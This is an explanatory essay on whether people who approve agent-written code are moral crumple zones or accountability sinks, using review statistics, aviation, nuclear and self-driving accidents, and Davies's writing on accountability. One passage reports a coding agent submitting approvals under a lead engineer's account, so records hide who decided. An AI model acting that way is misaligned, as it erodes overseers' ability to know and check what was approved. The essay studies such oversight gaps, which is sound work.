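# Code reviewers as moral crumple zones and accountability sinks for agent-written software

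## How agent-written code is approved and what it means to own it

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in many steps, including reading existing code, writing changes, running tests and submitting the result. Anthropic makes one such agent, Claude Code. The company's deputy security chief, Clinton, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that agents write about 80% of the code it adds to its products. Many organisations still want a person's recorded approval before an agent's change is merged into the shared code. If the change later fails, the record shows who approved it, and under a popular rule of thumb, "you merged it, you own it", that person is responsible for the failure.

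Two terms from writing on automation describe possible problems with the rule. The approver may be a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over it. Or the approval may be an accountability sink, an arrangement that stops complaints about a decision from reaching anyone who can change it. Whether either term fits depends on what approvers do in practice and what "own" means.

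### From task to release

A person, the requester, starts a change by giving the agent a task. Older tools suggested a line or two of code at a time, and the developer accepted or rejected each suggestion, so a person saw every line before it shipped. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) describes how agents can instead edit files, alter configurations and push changes without anyone looking at the individual steps.

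The agent submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a reviewer sees as a "diff" of lines added and removed. Automated checks (tests, and analysers that look for known kinds of flaw) then run on it. Organisations commonly block the merge until those checks pass and a minimum number of reviewers have approved, as Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* explains. By default, though, the checks on changes from GitHub's own agent, Copilot, don't run until a person allows them, because the checks can have access to sensitive secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to inspect the changes first.

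GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes the steps for approving a change. The reviewer opens the list of changed files, selects "Approve" and submits, with or without comments on particular lines. A reviewer can do all of this without reading the code. The merge then adds the change to the shared code, and a release, which is automatic in some companies, delivers that code to users.

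Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, traces one ordinary change through this path at Bashi AI, a London fintech start-up where he is technical lead. An engineer's account opened a pull request with 922 changed lines, marked as agent work, and it passed the required check. A script then updated it with the latest main code, which created a new revision. That revision was approved and passed the check again, and Manji's account merged it 0.7 minutes later. GitHub recorded the accounts, the revision, the check result and the times, but not who had decided to approve or merge the change.

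That gap matters at Bashi AI because agents there worked through people's accounts. Of 263 merges into the main code between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding those opened by automatic dependency updates, 71 rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted under Manji's name. He warns against counting all 71 as missing human decisions, because some of the approvals relayed a choice he had made himself, though he kept no record of which. The case shows that a name on an approval can be weak evidence of that person's judgement, but it comes from one small company and is described by the person whose account the agent used, so the proportion is little guide to other firms.

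Since September 2026, GitHub has also allowed the same delegation openly. Its AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count toward the required number, though the feature is in preview and administrators must switch it on (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Agents already do much of the reviewing. In the projects that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined, agents alone had reviewed 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that received any recorded review, people and agents together 34.3%, and people alone 8.1%. People may also look without leaving a trace, as the paper points out. According to Clinton, people at Anthropic review regulated or truly critical code and a sample of the automated approvals. So the slogan applies most naturally to changes that still need a human signature, which are likely to be among those where failure would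 do the most harm.

### Requester and approver

The person who signs off on agent-written code may be the one who started the agent. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, lets agents generate entire codebases while he does something else, but he commits the code himself so that he has to take ownership of it. He chose the task, the tool and when to stop, while a colleague who approves the same work made none of these choices. She usually sees only the finished diff, without the instructions that produced it or the attempts the agent abandoned.

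GitHub's rules partly reflect the difference. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. If a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who requested Copilot's work does not count toward the total, so someone else has to review it. If the repository requires none, a requester with merge permission can merge the agent's work without another person's review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in a sample of public GitHub projects. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. They caution that agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if the invoking developer counts as an independent reader of the agent's code, but less often if that developer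 counts as an author checking their own work. The data cannot show which description is right.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which is limited to fixes to software performance, uses the stricter measure, counting only approvals by someone other than the pull request's author. Reviewers approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Approved pull requests merged at nearly the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for humans, so in this sample the two groups differed mainly in how often they were approved.

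Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. However, the human reviewer in their sample was often the person who had requested the code.

### How people put the slogan

"You merged it, you own it" is shorthand for several related statements. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) says that when part of the code that ships comes from a model, the person accountable for it is "the developer who hits 'Merge.'" It also tells the person who used the AI, "Once you commit code, you're responsible for it." Committing records a change in the project's history, normally before anyone reviews it. The developer who commits and the developer who merges can be different people, and the article does not say how they share responsibility.

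Danjou, in *Your LLM Is Not a Colleague*, writes for requesters. He expects to merge around 650 pull requests this year, nearly all of them AI-assisted, and has no objection to agents writing code and reviewing one another's. "Just don't let them sign it," he concludes. "The commit has your name on it." He objects to the excuse "my LLM did that", which he calls a transfer of blame to something that cannot receive it. Senko, in *Your code is your responsibility, even if AI wrote it*, goes further and holds that anyone who submits a pull request attests that they fully understand what the code does.

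These statements are at their most convincing about the requester, who could have declined to submit work they did not understand. They do not carry over automatically to a colleague whose job is to read what others submit. (A fuller defence of the slogan has to supply the missing steps.)

Statements about responsibility are sometimes addressed to companies too. In the interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), Help Net Security asked Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president of product management at GitHub, whose incident it is when an AI-generated patch closes one security flaw and opens another: the developer's, the security team's or GitHub's. Oliveira replied that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests and that "customers decide what gets merged". The customer is usually an organisation, so his answer leaves open whether the organisation or the employee who merged the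 fix owns the result.

### A double charge

In a hypothetical case, an approver at a subscription company has three hours for code review this week. Twelve agent-written pull requests, totaling 4,800 changed lines, are waiting for her. One is an 1,800-line change to the billing service, which a colleague assigned to the agent. It passes its automated checks, and she approves it. The change merges and goes out with the next release, and the service charges customers twice.

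Three hours is realistic. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies. The median respondent reported spending about three hours a week on review, and the middle half reported between two and six. An approver who spread three hours evenly over the 4,800 lines would have to review about 27 lines a minute. The billing change would get about 67 minutes, and the other eleven pull requests would share the rest.

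Does she own the double charge? Her approval was one of its causes, in the sense that without it the change would have had to wait. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal responsibility from moral responsibility, and both from responsibility in the sense of a duty. Talk of owning code runs these together and adds a few more. Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?*, a developer's essay of August 2026, lists quality, security, debugging, operation and maintenance among the things one takes on by building software. For the billing change, at least five claims are worth separating:

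- She had the task of checking it. This duty existed before anything went wrong, and she can have carried it out properly even though the fault got through. That she had the duty does not show that the time allowed was enough for it.
- She has to answer questions about it. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision and respond to questions about it, whether or not one is at fault. Danjou's best argument belongs here: "the LLM decided to" ends a conversation from which a team could have learned something. The approver can explain why she accepted the change. The requester is better placed to explain why anyone wanted it built that way.
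- She has to repair the damage. Someone must withdraw the change, correct the code and arrange the refunds. A company may well give this to the team that runs the billing service, for the practical reason that they know it best.
- She deserves blame. Blameworthiness is a judgement on her conduct, and it needs more than her name on a record.
- She has to bear a cost or a sanction. Liability in this sense covers refunds and damages as well as a formal warning or a lost bonus, and an institution can impose it without finding anyone at fault.

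An employer could ask the approver for a full explanation, have another team do the repairs, pay the refunds itself and conclude that she did nothing wrong. It could also discipline her without asking her anything. "You own it" fits both outcomes, so it is worth asking people who use the phrase what they mean by it. Clinton writes that Anthropic's engineers concentrate on directing work and "owning final approval". People there read only part of the code, so owning an approval cannot always mean having read the change.

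### Control and knowledge

Of the five claims, blame has the strictest requirements. Philosophers usually require that a person had enough control over what they did and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

On one standard notion of control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its general entry on moral responsibility, a person has control if she could have done otherwise. The approver could have left the billing change unapproved or, in a repository that requires reviews, requested changes, which normally blocks the merge until the same reviewer approves. So she controlled her approval. She had much less control over the double charge, because she did not write the code or choose the agent, and in many companies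 she would not have set the three hours or the size of the queue either. Her control also depends on how hard it was to refuse. A reviewer who can send back an 1,800-line change without trouble has more control than one whose manager counts the delays.

Knowledge is harder to judge, because philosophers disagree about how much of it blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a demanding view, on which people are blameworthy only if they were aware that they were acting wrongly, all things considered. On weaker views, they need only have believed that the act had the features that made it wrong, or have had the capacity to notice those features.

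The approver did not know that the change would charge customers twice, but she may well have known that she was approving code she had not read closely. On the demanding view, that could count against her only if she also saw that approving it was wrong, given what else she had to do that week. If it is enough that she could have noticed the fault, her beliefs matter less than whether a competent reviewer could have found it, given 67 minutes and passing checks.

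## The moral crumple zone, and whether an approver is in one

Suppose the company concludes that a competent reviewer would have found the fault, and blames the approver for the double charge. That alone would not put her in a moral crumple zone, because the term covers a narrower situation. People who supervise automated systems make mistakes, and they deserve some of the blame they get.

Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a collision and absorb the force, which protects the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the reverse, in which a person protects the technology. When a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal responsibility while the technology keeps its reputation. Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

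Elish argues that operators get more blame than their limited control warrants, and that this blame protects the system, which still looks sound while the human looks like its faulty part. She says this protection makes a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat. *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a University of Miami School of Law summary of an earlier version of the paper, suggests that operators get the blame because control has spread across many people and machines, but law and intuition still assign responsibility to an individual.

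### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish begins with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Water circulating through the plant carries heat away from the reactor core. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of that circulation. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup systems started, but workers had left valves on those systems' pipes closed after a test two days earlier.

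The operators in the control room could see very little of this. No indicator showed the closed valves. They had to judge how much cooling water there was using readings from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

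Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they acted on misleading readings, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not failed.

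Her other main case is Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so control passed to the pilots. The flight computers also stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up. One of the pilots pulled back on his stick and raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

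The cockpit's design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his stick, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but each time a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

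These pilots had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish writes that they should have had enough time and knowledge to recover, but she argues that automation had prepared them badly, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring Airbus systems. French investigators listed cockpit feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots.

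Elish also points to rules that place responsibility on the pilot. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

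French judges have since disagreed about who was responsible. In 2023 a court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, though civil liability remained, as Bir reports in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), it held them "solely and entirely responsible" and said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". Each company received the maximum fine, €225,000, and both said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

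The appeal ruling supports Elish's view that the causes lay well beyond the cockpit. It also shows that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, or can exist for newspaper readers but not for a court. So anyone who says a person is in one should also say when, and who is blaming them.

### The Uber safety driver

Elish opens her paper with a crash that had not yet had legal consequences when she wrote. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

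*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to alert the driver during that second.

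Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of its test vehicles from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at the drivers, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the recordings.

Still, Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It found that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was reading work messages on a different phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.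 By law, its investigations do not assign blame.

In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. In September 2020, Vasquez, the car's safety driver, was facing a charge of negligent homicide, according to the law journal note *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

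Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Meyer, 2019). But only Vasquez was convicted, and she had not switched off the Volvo's braking or decided that one driver was enough. She was at fault, but she also seems to have taken more than her share of the blame. Many approvers who let a defect through will likewise have been less careful than they should have been, but they can still be blamed too much.

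### The work that automation leaves to people

At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Psychologists had known for decades that people do this kind of job badly. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including watching the automation for faults. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

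Bainbridge also saw a deeper problem in asking operators to check an automatic system that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. She called checking such a system "an impossible task". Operators' skills also fade without practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running the process manually, which later operators would not have done.

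One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log. Bainbridge noted that this was unreliable because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A recorded approval has the same weakness, since a reviewer can approve code without noticing what it does.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, as a solution that makes a problem worse. Mandatory human approval could be one if requesters and managers check less because they know an approver will look. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to people who monitor AI agents doing office work.

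Her argument applies only partly to code review. The half-hour limit concerns people who watch for a rare event, and a reviewer who reads a diff line by line is doing something more active. The NTSB cites a more relevant finding from research on automation, that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A reviewer who has seen fifty sound changes from an agent may well read the fifty-first less closely. But that research comes from settings such as air traffic control and industrial monitoring, so applying it to programmers is a reasonable guess.

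### Four tests

Elish doesn't offer a checklist, but her definition and cases suggest four tests:

- Limited control: other people designed the system, chose what it displayed or set the working conditions, so the person could affect the outcome only in part.
- Formal responsibility: a rule, a role or a record names this person as the one who answers for the result.
- Disproportionate blame: the person takes a larger share of the blame than their share of control would justify.
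- A shielded designer or organisation: because the blame falls on this person, others escape consequences or scrutiny that they would otherwise have faced.

Formal responsibility is the least essential, because someone can be blamed even when no rule makes them responsible. But it helps explain why blame falls on the pilot rather than the engineer.

Proportion is the hardest to apply, because there is no unit for measuring blame or control. In practice, applying it means comparing what happened to this person with what happened to others who had as much control or more. In the Uber case this is fairly easy, because one person was convicted of a crime and the company was not.

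In the billing example, the approver had limited control, but she did decide how to divide her three hours. She could have spent all of them on the billing change, at ten lines a minute, and left the other eleven pull requests waiting. Whether that would have been enough time depends on how much of such a change a reviewer can check, and she could have let the others wait only if she was free enough to refuse.

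The kind of fault also matters. If a line in the change plainly submitted the payment twice, she had a fair chance of catching it. But if the customer pays twice only when the payment provider is slow to respond and the new code retries, every line she read might have looked correct.

Formal responsibility is easier to establish. Her name is on the approval, and according to the slogan, she owns the result. But we don't know what the company told its reviewers an approval means. It might mean that she had read every line, or only that she had no objection. The colleague who gave the agent the task could be formally responsible too.

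The example stops at the double charge, so we can't tell whether she is blamed disproportionately. She would be if her manager recorded "insufficient review" as the cause and gave her a formal warning, but said nothing to the colleague who requested the change or the people who set the review hours. She would not be if the company treated her approval as one of several failures, along with the missing test for repeated charges and the decision to accept 1,800 lines at once, and dealt with each of them.

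The shield would have to work differently here than it did for Airbus. Customers who paid twice will complain to the company and will probably never learn the approver's name, so she can't protect her employer from them. Blaming her could still protect people inside the company, such as the manager who set the workload or the team that chose the agent. The vendor might also benefit if the company decides its reviewer failed and never asks why the agent wrote the fault.

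The reasoning behind autopilot certification could apply even without a formal certificate. If a company's process assumes that a person will catch the agent's errors, the company can treat every error that reaches customers as that person's error.

A practical way to check whether blaming a person has protected the rest of the system is to look at what changed after the failure. After its crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. If a company's only response to the double charge is to tell reviewers to be more careful, it has treated the rest of its process as sound.

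So the example meets two of the tests, at least in part, and leaves the other two open. Whether the approver becomes a moral crumple zone depends on what the company does next.

### How an approver differs from a pilot

The most obvious objection to placing the approver in a moral crumple zone is that the approver had more time. The crew of Flight 447 had less than five minutes and a driver in Tempe had seconds, while the approver had over an hour for the billing change and could perhaps have gone back to it the next day.

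Bainbridge's paper supports the objection. She distinguishes processes that operators can shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that they must keep stable while they work out what is wrong. An unmerged pull request is like a process that is already shut down. Customers are no worse off while it waits, unless it fixes something urgent.

One reply is that the approver had to review 4,800 lines in the hours she had, with no alarm to show which lines mattered. The pilots knew they were in an emergency, whereas she thought she was approving a routine change. This reply is good if the employer fixes both the reviewer's hours and her queue, but poor if she could have taken another day.

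An approver can also read the whole change, whereas the control room at Three Mile Island did not display what its operators needed to know. But a fault may come from the way new code interacts with old code or with another company's service, neither of which appears in the diff.

Passing checks can mislead a reviewer much as the full tank misled the operators. They show only that the code passed the tests someone wrote. If nobody wrote one for repeated charges, the result looks the same whether or not the fault is there. But the approver can open the tests and see what they cover, while the operators had no other gauge of the water level. She could have remedied part of her ignorance by taking the time to read the tests.

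A team can often undo a merge within minutes, while a plane crash is permanent. This difference in stakes should usually make blame milder. But undoing the merge only restores the code. It doesn't return the customers' money, and if the change had exposed private data instead, nobody could have made that data private again.

When a change can be reversed, other people also have control over it after the approver has finished. The company could have released the billing change to a small group of customers first and watched for duplicate payments. If it released the change to everyone at once, it was partly responsible for the size of the loss. So when mistakes are easy to undo, the approver bears less of the responsibility for those that do serious damage.

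Elish's cases also made the news, which few software faults do. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, and much of her evidence is news coverage. If approvers are blamed for software faults, it will mostly happen in incident reports and performance reviews that outsiders never see, so her cases cannot show how often it happens.

### When the label does not fit

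Elish says that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and she gives the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as an exception. It gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not. The technician would then give another dose.

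The technician was the nearest human and had made a typing mistake, but a *New York Times* headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and numerous lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish offers two reasons why the blame didn't fall on the technicians. The accidents became public slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could tell that something was wrong only when patients reported pain.

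The same could happen with agent-written code. If engineers at the subscription company spend a week tracing the double charge before anyone assigns blame, and find that no reviewer could have seen it in the diff, the approver may get no blame. She would not be in a moral crumple zone, even though she had little control and a great deal of formal responsibility.

The label would also be wrong if the blame she got matched what she did. Suppose the fault was obvious on the first screen of the change, and she had a free afternoon but approved it without opening the file. Her employer blames her, but also holds the requester responsible for submitting the work and a manager responsible for the missing test. Approvers who also requested the change will more often deserve the blame they get, because they had more control over the change.

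A third possibility is that she takes unfair blame without shielding the system or anyone else from it. The company might discipline her harshly but also shorten the review queue, limit the size of agents' changes and demand an explanation from the vendor.

Finally, the warning may have nothing to do with the agent. Some employers have always been hard on reviewers who let a fault through. If this employer would have given the same warning over an 1,800-line change that a colleague had written by hand, the approver may have a good complaint about how it treats reviewers, but Elish's concept adds little to that complaint because it is about automated systems. The company could check by comparing the case with its incident reports from before it adopted agents.

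## The accountability sink, and how it differs from the crumple zone

The billing failure could also end with nobody taking the blame. The company refunds its customers, the approver points to the passing checks, her manager points to her approval, and the following week another 4,800 lines are waiting for review. Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, calls arrangements like this accountability sinks in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024).

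He has defined the term in two ways that don't quite match. In Salon's interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he said that a sink produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". In the book, he writes that a sink "has to break a link", by preventing the people a decision affects from influencing how the system works. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note that quotes this passage, gives the example of a senior manager at a hotel company who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. When a guest later arrives and his room isn't ready, the clerk can offer him a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to tell the manager what her decision has done.

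That decision has an owner, but the guest can't reach her, so the example fits the second definition better than the first. The second definition also suits code approval better, because the record usually names the approver. It also seems closer to what Davies cares about, since he told Salon that "the broken feedback link" needs rebuilding, not accountability as such.

### The gate attendant and the squirrels

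Sustrik's essay *Accountability Sinks*, on the blog 250bpm, quotes at length one of Davies's examples, in which an airline gives a passenger's seat to somebody with more frequent-flyer points. The passenger complains to the gate attendant, who can't do anything, and company policy doesn't let him speak to anyone who can. Davies observes that the airline can speak as an anonymous corporation, while the passenger has to reply as if the corporation were the person at the desk. Some passengers shout at the attendant and others walk away furious, but in both cases the people who wrote the policy hear nothing about it.

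The sink is the arrangement, not the attendant herself. It gives her the job of hearing complaints but no means of acting on them or passing them on.

The other example is from April 1999, when 440 ground squirrels, then briefly fashionable as pets, arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on a KLM flight from Beijing. They had no import papers, so they couldn't go on to the buyer in Athens, and nobody could send them back. On the Dutch agriculture department's orders, airport staff put all 440 through an industrial shredder. As far as Davies could reconstruct the officials' reasoning, they had expected to destroy animals only rarely and saw the rule mainly as a threat to make people careful about paperwork.

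KLM's management later called the order unethical. It said its employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies concludes that the only safeguard was a vague expectation that the staff would disobey if the result looked grotesque enough. He doubts anyone had told them this, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth.

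KLM's phrase put some of the fault on the people at the shredder, although they had little power over the order. This conflicts with Davies's "fundamental law of accountability", which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. No automated system made decisions at Schiphol, so it isn't one of Elish's cases, but blame began to fall on people within an accountability sink there once the outcome became embarrassing.

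### Planned, unplanned and useful sinks

Davies set out to write about managers being bad people. After about a year, he told Salon, he realised that a modern economy can't run if individuals have to make every decision personally. Some decisions are also better when they are impersonal. For example, most people want judges to follow the written law, which means handing the decision over to a policy.

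In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, a post on his blog, he writes that managers build some sinks to protect themselves, while others appear because an organisation makes decisions on an industrial scale. A Working Library retells one of his examples, in which Fox News repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines, though apparently no one there had decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep the audience, and the stories followed from that. Similarly, if a company praises teams for merging quickly, its code reviewers may start to read less, even though no manager decided that they should.

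Sustrik, who used to help keep Gmail running at Google, thinks formal processes do more good than harm, though he suspects their deepest purpose is to manage responsibility. He argues that organisations should often want to limit accountability. Tenure lets academics pursue research that may fail. Venture capitalists expect founders to try to succeed but don't hold them to account if they fail. Google tells its engineers to write "blameless" postmortems, which describe what contributed to an outage without accusing anyone, because people who fear punishment stop reporting problems.

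In one of Sustrik's examples, Robin Lee Wascher, a controller at Los Angeles airport, cleared an airliner in February 1991 to land on a runway where a commuter plane was waiting. The planes collided and 35 people died. When she realised what must have happened, she told her supervisor which plane the airliner had hit. Nobody punished her. Sustrik argues that buying a second ground radar, relocating lights that interfered with the controllers' work and relieving controllers of minor duties would do far more for safety than firing one average controller.

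Readers of Sustrik's essay objected that several of its examples aren't sinks. One pointed out that Wascher took responsibility instead of hiding behind the procedure. The objection is right under Davies's second definition. A blameless postmortem removes blame, but it is meant to carry information to people who can change the system, whereas a sink keeps that information from them. So an organisation can spare a person blame without losing the feedback. However, another reader raised the XZ backdoor, malicious code that somebody planted in a widely used compression tool, and Sustrik agreed that relaxing accountability is pointless when someone is acting against you.

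### "The model did it"

Agent-written software has at least three places where a complaint could stop: the agent, the process and the approver. (Davies's examples come from elsewhere, so this is an application of his idea.)

Suppose a reviewer asks about a pull request that relies on a nonexistent software library, and the requester says that the agent wrote it. Willison (2025) quotes an essay by Simon Højberg about colleagues who skim their own pull requests and meet criticism with "whoopsie, Claude wrote that". The broken link here runs from the reviewer to the requester. Her criticism should change how he works, perhaps by leading him to set smaller tasks or read the result before submitting it, but he has deflected it onto the agent.

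*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes an "ethics sink", which is close to an accountability sink. An ethics sink forms when people mistakenly treat an AI system as a moral agent, which hides that no responsible person is answering for the decision. Schmitz and Bryson, writing about government offices, argue that holding people responsible depends on their responding to penalties. An AI system can't be relied on to respond, because its operators can change or delete whatever makes it do so. They also argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions, so an organisation that has one could have avoided it.

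People used the excuse of blaming the computer before coding agents existed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists it among several barriers to accountability. Another is calling errors "bugs", which makes it harder to see them as something a person did wrong.

In a team that requires approvals, the agent is probably the weakest candidate of the three, because the record has a person's name on it. Danjou and others also promote the slogan partly to stop people from using "the model did it" as an excuse. But that statement can be true and worth knowing, and it creates a sink only if everyone treats it as the whole explanation. If the subscription company finds that its agent often writes retries that charge customers twice, somebody should tell the vendor and reconsider which tasks to give the agent.

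### "It was approved and the checks passed"

Customers who paid twice will call the company's support line. The person who answers can refund them, much as the hotel clerk could offer a voucher, but their complaint may end with the refund.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that meaningful accountability includes both a way to contest a bad decision and the capacity to correct the process behind it. Its example is Cigna, an American health insurer whose doctors reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients received a vague letter and could appeal, but a successful appeal settles only one claim, and the insurer can go on denying others in batches.

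An engineer at the subscription company who asks how the double charge got through may hear that the change was approved and passed its checks. Everyone followed the procedure. The requester expected the reviewer to catch mistakes, the reviewer relied partly on the checks, and whoever wrote the checks expected a reviewer to catch whatever the checks missed. The manager saw that every change had an approval. None of them decided that it was acceptable to release code that might charge people twice, so this case fits Davies's first definition as well as his second.

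The record can't settle the matter, because an approval doesn't show what the approver understood. Farrag and Saber (2026) note in *Where Accountability Lives* that this was true before coding agents existed. They also discuss a related idea, the responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to understand it.

An accountability sink breaks the link between a failure and whoever sets the rules for review. Sustrik's distinction between a process that people choose for themselves and one imposed from above helps show when this happens. His team at Google chose its own procedures and revised them after outages. If the billing team can halve the permitted size of an agent's change the day after the double charge, "it was approved and the checks passed" is a useful first finding, because the team learns that its rules let this fault through. If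 the rules come from a department that never reads incident reports, reviewers have little reason to do more than comply.

An approver has one advantage over the staff at Schiphol, because refusing is officially part of her job. But Davies's point about the hundredth order still applies if nearly everything she sees deserves approval.

### Blaming the approver

Some writers on software use "accountability sink" for the person who takes the blame. Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, applies it to a freelance writer whose summer reading guide recommended books that a chatbot had invented. Doctorow argues that, given the writer's workload, his real job was "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes". Blodgett (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur*, extends this to engineers who spend their days correcting agents' code. In medicine, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024),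 in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that clinicians may unfairly absorb legal liability for errors they have limited control over.

Used this way, "sink" means almost the same thing as "moral crumple zone". By Davies's definition, a person who takes the blame is a sink only if that also stops complaints from going further. In Doctorow's own example, it didn't stop them. The embarrassed writer took the blame first, but his workload came to light when the journalist Jason Koebler, after interviewing him, noticed that he had produced nearly all of a 64-page supplement. When Koebler worked on similar lists as an intern, he was one of three, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department.

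Whether an inquiry gets that far depends on where the investigators decide to stop. Davies's post takes an example from Bovens and 't Hart, two writers on policy disasters. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* has several explanations, which can all be true. The company that made the boosters ignored warnings that the rubber seals were fragile in the cold, and it and NASA communicated poorly. NASA had also changed its policy from cancelling a launch over any concern to going ahead unless somebody could identify a specific danger, and competition for money pushed the agency to keep launching. Davies adds that people may choose their level of analysis according to whom they want to find responsible.

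The double charge has similar layers: the agent's faulty retry, the approver's failure to notice it, the missing test, the hours allowed for review and, higher up, the decision to buy the agent. An incident report that gives "insufficient review" as the cause is accurate, but it stops at the second layer. This breaks the link between the failure and the people responsible for the later layers.

Blame can break that link in another way. The approver knows better than anyone how little time she had and which parts of the change she skimmed. If she expects a formal warning, she has good reason to keep quiet about the skimming, and then the company loses its best evidence that the workload was too heavy. Google makes this argument for blameless postmortems, and it is also a reason to keep approvers answerable without making them afraid to admit what they skimmed.

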